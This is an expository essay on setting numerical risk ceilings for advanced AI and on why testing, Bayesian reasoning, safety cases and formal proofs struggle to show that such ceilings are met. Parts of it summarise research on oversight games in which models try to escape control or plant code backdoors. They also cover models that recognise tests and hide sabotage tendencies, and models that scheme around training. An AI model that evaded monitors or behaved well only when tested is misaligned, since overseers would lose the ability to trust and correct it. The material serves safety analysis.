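With a 1% chance of failure every month, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half in less than six years. To meet Russell's looser ceiling with monthly attempts, each attempt would need a failure rate below 1 in 1.2 billion. Compton's limit of 3 in a million for a single test equals the total risk that ceiling would allow over 300 years.

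### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Engels and colleagues also took a first step towards estimating such a failure rate. They studied a common plan for controlling AI systems that are smarter than people. In this plan, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for an even stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so if each works 90% of the time, a chain of three works only about 73% of the time.

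Researchers had language models play games against one another. One side, called Houdini, tried to escape oversight, and the other, called the Guard, tried to prevent this. They used the win rates of each pair of models to give every model two Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, one for playing Houdini and one for playing the Guard. They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

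The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was smart enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern. They then fitted lines to the scores from four games meant to resemble oversight, and calculated how often the best possible chain of checks would succeed when the final model was 400 points stronger than the first Guard. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to win about 10 times for every loss.

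| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminate other players without five villagers identifying it | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, with one debater on each side of a question | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Gain trust and escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

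Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap between the models grows.

The trends in ability are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general intelligence helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, and a longer chain of checks worked better as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, general intelligence helped the Houdinis more, mainly because smarter models wrote more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a smarter model was no more likely to fool the Guard. The researchers conclude that people should design oversight tasks so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from being smarter.

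These percentages are not estimates of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps. They told the models to be deceptive, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The models were also much weaker than today's. They say their method could estimate the real risk only if applied to more realistic settings.

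Still, the study roughly shows how far the evidence is from the proposed ceilings. Its best estimate of the failure rate is about 48%, while Russell's ceiling for a whole year is 1 in 100 million. To meet that ceiling, better oversight would have to lower the failure rate by a factor of tens of millions, and experiments with a few dozen games per pair of models could not measure a probability that small.

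### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues take a more gradual approach. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think such limits are more principled than capability thresholds because the public is concerned with how much harm a model may cause rather than its test scores.

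A company could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, to work out how capable a model may be before it needs more safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use for now.

Suppose the limit is that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups would try to use the model for such an attack each year, and that safeguards would stop 90% of them from getting useful help. Then:

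**20 × 10% × increase in each group's chance of success ≤ 1/10,000**

The model may therefore raise a group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. The company would look for a test result that corresponds to this increase, perhaps by comparing how well people do laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. That result would become the capability threshold the company uses to make release decisions.

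Their main reason for not using the limit directly is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, whereas testers can measure a model's abilities more easily. But the capability threshold still depends on those unreliable estimates. If 200 groups would try, rather than the 20 assumed in the example, the threshold is ten times too lenient, and the company cannot learn this from its test results.

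The indirect method has other advantages, though. The company makes its uncertain assumptions once, in advance, and outsiders can examine them. If it estimated the risk again for every release, it would be under pressure each time to find the new model safe.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, has published a risk management framework that follows a similar order. A company first sets a risk tolerance, then works out measurable targets for warning signs, such as test scores, and for how well safeguards must work once those signs appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies on whether they have set a risk tolerance. It gives one developer 4% on this criterion because the company used words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" without defining them. It recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally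 as a probability and a severity.

It argues that a company that releases a model will "operate with" some tolerance for risk whether or not it writes one down. This is a good reply to companies that say the science is too immature to set a number.

Governments have less evidence about what limit the public would support. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation on what thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. This is different from polling a representative sample of people on what chance of a catastrophe they would accept. Such a poll would also be hard to interpret, since many people struggle to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

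### False precision

The most common objection to a ceiling is that nobody can calculate the risk accurately enough to compare it with the ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the difficulty of setting thresholds partly to a "nascent understanding of AI risk" in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Russell partly agrees. When a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction, he called it "very difficult" because people do not understand how these systems work.

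Even experienced organizations can badly misjudge the risk of a new technology. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while many of its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

A rough estimate can still be useful if it is far enough from the ceiling. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is very uncertain, but every number in that range is at least 1,000 times Russell's looser ceiling.

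The objection is much stronger against a company that says it has met the ceiling. Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in a billion but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is fundamentally wrong. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' worst-case formula, the overall risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

Since nobody could be confident enough in such an analysis today, Russell's ceiling would probably forbid superintelligence for now, even if a particular system were safe. He seems willing to accept this. He compares superintelligence to a plane that will carry the whole world and never land, and told Whitworth that nobody should board unless "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". But he does not think the ban would have to be permanent, because he believes people can build safe superintelligence by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that companies are not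 following.

### Ignored benefits

A fixed ceiling takes no account of what people would gain from a model, unlike the balancing test in the FRONTIER Act. About 60 million people die every year. If an AI system prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year, while a risk at Russell's looser ceiling would cost 80 in expectation. Someone who cared only about the expected number of lives would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to:

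**600,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 13,000**

That is 7,500 times Russell's looser ceiling, so by this reasoning the ceiling could lead to many deaths. Russell's own comparison gives the objection some support. In Koch's account, he says that people accept nuclear risk partly because "the benefit is clear".

But the same calculation doesn't justify the risks that some researchers think companies are taking now. A yearly risk of 1.05% means 84 million expected deaths a year. An AI system that prevented every death on Earth would save fewer people than that in the same year. Its benefits could last much longer than the danger, which would strengthen the case for taking the risk, but extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

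Counting lives also ignores who decides to take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passengers, a family of three. The driver at least asks them first. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports that Russell makes a similar point about companies that expose everyone to a risk without their consent. Russell told reporters that governments are neglecting their duty if they let these companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

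A government could respond to both concerns by setting a ceiling that no benefit can override and balancing risks against benefits below it. British nuclear regulation already does something similar, applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle below its upper limit. Setting the ceiling for AI would be difficult because people who expect enormous benefits will want it to be much higher than Russell does.

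### Manipulation

A company that must keep its risk estimate below a ceiling has a reason to produce a low one, which is easy when the estimate depends on several uncertain assumptions. Suppose a company multiplies five factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often safeguards would fail. If it chooses a value for each that is defensible but three times too low, its final estimate will be 243 times too low.

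Verbal standards don't prevent this, because a company can stretch "acceptable" or "very low" even more easily. With a number, a critic can at least find the assumption that most affects the result and ask the company to justify it. But the critic can do this only if the company publishes its calculation, and some of the details could help attackers.

Tegmark's hope that companies will agree on a shared estimate is not enough protection, since they all have an interest in a low one. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the ceiling, specifying the method and having independent experts supply the most uncertain values. It could also require companies to use the upper end of the experts' range. If those upper values were too cautious, the estimate in the five-factor example would be too high instead of too low, and a safe model might be delayed. Whether the delay is justified depends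 on how much harm it would do and how bad the catastrophe would be.

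## What evidence could show that a ceiling is met

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long record of use without failure. A short record can rule out common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes far more testing than anyone can do.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one result does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians claim 95% confidence that p is below some limit if a system at that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. They find the limit by solving:

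**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure to support the looser of Stuart Russell's ceilings, 1 in 100 million per year.

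Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so the developer needs about 50% more testing, whereas a ceiling ten times lower requires ten times as much. A single failure during the tests raises the 3 to about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

Running many copies at once does not solve the problem. A million copies would accumulate 300 million years of operation in 300 years. But if the ceiling applies to all the copies together, each copy is allowed only a millionth of the risk, so the developer needs a million times as many years of operation to show that the ceiling is met. The test then takes 300 million years again, even with a million copies running.

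Developers can test for smaller events, such as harmful answers, much more easily than for catastrophes. If a model refuses all of 3,000 dangerous requests, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful answers below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But if people send it a million such requests a year, it could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers. The developer would then have to estimate how many of those answers lead to a catastrophe, which the tests do not measure.

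### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

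Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. They calculated that even if this trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix takes longer and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

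That figure comes from a second paper published the same year. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should expect after a system has run without failure for a time t₀. Their answer for the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

**P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

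Two years without a failure therefore support only a 50% chance of two more, and about a 9% chance of another twenty. Someone must observe a billion failure-free hours before claiming a 50% chance of a billion more.

Faster computers have removed some of this difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after almost 20 years and noted that engineers could now simulate very large numbers of tests, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulated conditions were realistic and whether the checking software noticed every failure. Similarly, AI developers can run millions of test conversations in a day but often cannot tell how well the results predict behavior in real use.

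### Why clean tests count for less with AI

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials from the same range of situations the system will meet in use. Engineers can roughly describe those situations for a reactor's shutdown system, but a general-purpose model receives requests that nobody anticipated, and some users try to make it fail. A flaw that affects one request in ten million would rarely appear in random testing, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time and tell others how.

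Developers partly compensate by hiring experts to attack the model before release. This finds many more flaws than random testing, but it does not give a failure rate, because the experts choose what to try. If 50 experts find nothing in a month, the developer still does not know how likely a larger or more patient group would be to succeed.

The trials also need to be independent. A thousand versions of the same question about a virus may reveal little more than ten would, so the n in the rule of three can be far smaller than the number of tests. The system must also stay the same, but developers often update their models and give them new tools.

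The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only for that reason. Suppose evaluators are 70% sure that a model has no tendency at all to sabotage its users' work. They think there is a 20% chance that it has one which enough tests would expose, and a 10% chance that it has one and hides it during tests. A very long series of clean tests removes the 20% but leaves the other two possibilities as they were:

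**0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 87.5%**

The evaluators cannot raise their confidence above 87.5% by running more tests of that kind. The calculation follows a result in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which studies how doubts about the independence of tests affect what assessors may claim about nuclear safety systems and self-driving cars.

They also found that a long run of tests without a failure can eventually lower confidence. Suppose an assessor believes that a system fails once in 100,000 trials. It should then fail about ten times in a million. If it never fails, the assessor has reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. The effect disappears if the system might be perfect, as a very simple shutdown program might be. Nobody expects a large AI model to be perfect, so a flawless record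 over millions of varied tests should prompt a developer to examine the tests.

### What earlier evidence can add

Besides a system's test results, developers know how they built it, how similar systems behaved and what they found when they inspected its parts. A Bayesian assessor can include all of this in the prior belief, or "prior". But Bayesian methods normally require a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have evidence for that much detail, and when tests produce no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer.

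Bishop and colleagues introduced a more cautious version in 2011, known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000". The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to self-driving cars and gave a general formula. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding goal ε, and let b be the less demanding limit that the system actually has to meet. After n clean tests, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's belief is:

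**confidence that the rate is below b = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]**

In the worst case, the system only just achieves the goal if the assessor is right, and narrowly fails to meet the limit if the assessor is wrong. A system that missed the limit by more would probably have failed during the tests.

In an example from Salako and Zhao, θ is 75%, ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. The formula gives 95% confidence after about 20,500 clean tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three, so a fairly strong prior belief reduces the testing needed by about a third. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but decision-makers use them in much the same way.

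The saving remains about a third as the limit falls, as long as the goal stays ten times stricter than the limit. The table shows the same calculation for several yearly ceilings.

| Yearly ceiling | Example | Clean years needed with no prior | Clean years needed with 75% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | American limit for damage to a reactor core | 30,000 | 20,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons, if it applies per year | 300,000 | 205,000 |
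| 1 in 10 million | Illustrative limit for one AI model causing at least 1,000 deaths | 30 million | 20.5 million |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser ceiling for extinction | 300 million | 205 million |

Operating a system for a realistic period would barely change a developer's confidence that it meets Russell's ceiling. A developer that starts 75% confident and then observes 1,000 years without a failure becomes 75.0002% confident. To end at 95%, it must in practice start at 95%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found in 1993 that an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to start with that confidence.

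The method is also conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, so the result can still be far too optimistic if the 75% is too high or the tests are not independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025) add in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a suitable prior for "the failure rate is below b" also suits "the system will get through next year without failing".

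### Where strong prior confidence comes from

Aviation regulators do approve software that nobody could test for long enough. Rushby and colleagues compared the thousand or so test flights before an aircraft's approval with the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014. They argue that the approval makes sense if the development process gives regulators high confidence that the software contains no serious faults at all. If p₀ is the probability that it has none, and q is the chance per flight that faulty software fails, then:

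**P(no failure in n flights) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)^n**

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. Software that is 99% likely to be free of serious faults has at least a 99% chance of never failing seriously, however long airlines use it.

An argument that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability has the same form. If a model can't help anyone make weapons, it makes no difference whether a thousand people or a billion ask it to. This is why developers have relied so heavily on this argument, and they lose a lot when they can no longer make it, because every additional user adds to the risk once a model has the ability. Even 99% confidence that the ability is missing leaves a 1% chance that it is present. That is a million times Russell's looser ceiling, so meeting the ceiling would also require evidence that harm is very unlikely even if the model has the ability.

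Rushby and colleagues also explain how confidence in an aircraft type can grow after approval. At first, regulators need only enough confidence to cover the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. The record from those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group before everyone else. This would help with frequent or limited harms, but much less with a disaster that the first stage could cause on its own, or with a model that behaves well until it has more access.

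Confidence could also come from a separate safety system that is simple enough to verify. A self-driving car's main software is too complex for this, but engineers can thoroughly check a simple system that only brings the car safely to a stop. Zhao and colleagues argue that evidence about such a system can support a strong prior that the whole car is safe. A simple device that cuts off an AI system's computing power might play a similar role. But it would have to work against every serious threat, and it couldn't undo advice a model had already given to someone building a weapon.

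### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer without enough test data could still calculate a very low risk from theory. Philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a calculation rarely justifies the number it produces. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion really gives the chance if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

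**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is:

**1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 1 million**

The overall risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise, or lowering its result to 1 in a trillion, would change the overall risk by only about 0.1%. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' worst-case formula, the overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

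One in a million is 100 times Russell's looser ceiling. If a flawed argument still leaves only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the developer must get the chance of a flaw below 1 in 100,000 to meet the ceiling. Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes:

- Researchers who studied medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
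- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

None of these groups resembles a team writing a safety case for AI, which would have more time and more reviewers. But that team's error rate would need to be about one-hundredth of the lower of the two retraction estimates, and it would be working in a field with far less settled theory.

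Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its calculations. Reviewers can fix calculation errors by repeating the calculations. For frontier AI, the theory is the weakest part, but even a well-established theory cannot justify an extremely small risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, reports that one particle physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater.

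If the calculated risk is moderate, such as 40%, a flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. If the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, however, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower.

Another objection is that this reasoning leads to despair, because any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. In the example, the risk from flawed reasoning would then fall to about 1 in a billion, well below Russell's ceiling. Independence is hard to achieve for AI. One argument might rest on tests of behaviour and another on studies of the model's internal workings, but if the same model wrote the software for both, a single deception could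 defeat both arguments.

### Estimating the risk from its parts

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are, including ones that have never happened. They map the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each chain and add up the results. This works fairly well because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published an adaptation for AI, in which assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and judge how severe and how likely each harm is. Few of the steps between ability and harm have any failure record, so experts have to estimate most of the probabilities.

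In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about biological risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 1,200 times the ceiling of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used as an illustration. With safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

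These figures are more useful than a verbal rating because they separate the danger from the effect of precautions. Nobody can check the 1.5%, but the experts were wrong about a related prediction. They generally did not expect a model to do that well on the troubleshooting test until around 2030, and testers found that one already had. Since the experts misjudged the pace of AI by about five years, they may also have misjudged its consequences.

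For cyberattacks, SaferAI published nine risk models in December 2025. Each divides a type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models playing the role of experts estimated these values from test scores. A computer then drew many random combinations of the estimates to produce a range for each result. The range reflects disagreement about the inputs but leaves out any kind of attack that nobody included.

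### Scoring a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in a safety argument instead of the risk itself. They used the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) for arguing that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk. Testers can check the model's ability to carry out known attacks. For new kinds of attack, the developer relies on noticing them after release and responding quickly.

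Barrett and colleagues scored part of that second argument, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more days and shutting down the model within one more. Purely for illustration, they assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% support to these three steps. They also assigned probabilities to four supporting assumptions, including one that a shutdown rehearsal resembled a real emergency.

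Multiplying all seven confidence numbers gave 20% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a negative number, which was rounded up to zero. The two results are compatible because the second method gives only a lower bound, and the methods nearly agree when every part of the argument is strong. Both led to the requirement of about 99.3% confidence in each part.

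Multiplying assumes that the parts are independent, which is doubtful here because the same staff and budget might support all three steps. It also assumes that every part is necessary. If a developer had two separate ways to detect an attack, each sufficient alone, adding the second would raise confidence instead of lowering it. Low scores may therefore partly reflect the argument's structure.

Barrett and colleagues then looked for a repeatable way to supply the probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often events happened than the site's human forecasts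 were.

They next asked the panel about eight objections to the cyber safety case. It put the chance that each objection was correct at:

- 62% to 73% for seven of them, including that evaluators might choose biased tests under pressure (66%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a model down (67%)
- 19% for the objection that models might scheme and get around further training

When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but says little about its accuracy. Fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. The researchers could also look up the answers to the Metaculus questions, but nobody can yet check whether 19% is a good estimate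 for scheming. It would be particularly unwise to let a model supply that estimate for itself or a closely related model.

Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Their method requires someone to assess the risk from any doubt that remains at the end. If the doubt is whether the developer would notice a new kind of attack, the assessor has to estimate the harm from something nobody has imagined. They suggest doing more to make society resilient to attacks, which helps even when an attack is a surprise.

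### Do rough numbers help or mislead?

Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoided a numerical limit, arguing that numerical thresholds for frontier AI "cannot currently be evaluated reliably" and that linking test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist. Some software engineers take the same view of their own field. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect consider such numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to delude themselves.

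They reply that people who reject numbers still have to decide which safety practices work better, and "better" means that accidents happen less often. If a careful calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence, they count this as a benefit, because the public learns something that a list of completed procedures would hide. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on AI risk, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but when someone has to choose, and doing nothing is also a choice, there is nothing better to use.

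Both sides are partly right because they have different uses for numerical estimates in mind. No estimate can currently show that a tiny ceiling has been met, but comparing rough estimates can reveal a disagreement that people could investigate. If one reviewer puts the chance that monitoring would fail at 2% and another puts it at 40%, they could have a team try to get past the monitoring.

Risk estimates would deserve more trust if the experts who produce them also made predictions that others could check within months, such as how many attacks monitoring will miss in a trial or how a new model will score on an evaluation. Experts whose short-term forecasts are poor should have their long-term forecasts given less weight. This would make it harder for a developer to choose the experts whose estimates suit it best, though it would not validate an estimate of 1 in 100 million.

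In their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini described three choices for society when a requirement is stricter than anyone can demonstrate: do without the system, use it while admitting that confidence is limited, or openly accept a higher risk. They wanted the last choice treated as a political decision about acceptable risk, so that engineers would not feel obliged to overstate the evidence. In 2011 they added that the limits on what can be demonstrated can change, and that engineers should favour designs that make evidence easier to collect. A developer following this advice might give up some performance for a system that is simple enough to inspect or has a part small enough to verify by formal proof.

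## Proofs and guaranteed safe AI

Testing shows how a system behaved in the cases someone tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every case. In formal verification, an engineer describes a system in a precise language, states a property it must have, and produces a proof that a computer can check. Such a proof can rule out even a fault that would appear once in a trillion trials. But the proof is about the description, so it protects people only if the description matches reality and the property matches what they care about.

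### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). They expect a hostile system to find any weakness its designers missed. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so people could let an AI they don't trust write the proofs and then check them with simple software they do trust.

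Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips and other machines to refuse any program or instruction without an acceptable proof. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machines and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them.

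Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. They do not expect to verify large neural networks directly because they consider the inner workings "far too messy". The provably safe system would be used instead of the frontier model, so nobody would have to certify the model itself.

A proof rules out an attack only if the proof's assumptions hold. For example, a proof that nobody can log in without a password assumes that the computer's memory keeps what the program stores there. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware's physical properties. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Tegmark and Omohundro would verify the hardware too, but that proof would need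 its own assumptions about physics and manufacturing.

### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined Bengio, Russell and 13 others in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
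- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification within the world model and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure

They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

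Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Level 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
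| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Level 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | Level 10: a reliable limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure, which holds as long as the world model is right. If the verifier proves that failure is impossible, that bound is zero.

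A high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. Suppose a developer writes the rule "never give harmful advice" in plain English and has a second AI interpret it. This is a level 2 specification. Even a perfect proof that a chatbot follows the rule would show only that the second AI does not classify the chatbot's answers as harmful.

In symbols, π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m is the world model and ψ is the specification, which gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the probability of a harmful outcome, the verifier has to establish that:

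**ψ(π, m) ≤ r**

This is the risk limit r from the general form of a confidence standard. The confidence level c is then how sure people are that m and ψ are right, and the proof does not raise c. Ord and colleagues describe errors in theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof almost rules out errors of calculation, but not the other two kinds.

World models must also handle events with no reliable probability, such as how a particular person will respond to an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list every response considered possible and that the verifier check the specification against each one. This avoids inventing probabilities, but if the list is very long, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful system is safe.

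### A worked example

Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a chemical tank and adjusts it once a minute. The specification is that the tank must never get hotter than 100°C. In the world model, the reaction adds between 0 and 2 degrees each minute, and the controller can remove between 0 and 5. If T is the temperature, h the heat added and u the cooling:

**next T = T + h − u, where 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 5**

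The model gives no probabilities for h, so the proof has to work for every value in the range. The engineers add a simple override that takes over from the network whenever the tank is above 98 degrees and removes at least 2 degrees a minute. The proof then has two cases:

- If the tank is at 98 degrees or below, it can warm by at most 2 degrees in the next minute, so it will not pass 100.
- If the tank is between 98 and 100 degrees, the override removes at least as much heat as the reaction can add, so the temperature cannot rise.

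A tank that starts at or below 100 degrees therefore never exceeds 100 degrees, whatever the network does. Nobody had to understand the network to prove this, and the engineers can replace it without writing a new proof. The specification is at level 3, the world model is at level 3 if experts have audited it, and the proof is short enough for level 10.

A real plant may have thousands of interacting variables, so engineers look for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. For the tank, the certificate is the set of temperatures up to 100 degrees, because the system cannot leave that set. Certificates for complicated plants are very hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann therefore suggests training AI to search for them and using a small trusted program to check them.

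The proof fails if the world model is wrong, for example because a pump jams, a thermometer sticks or an impurity speeds up the reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the system will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least:

**(1 − ε)^n**

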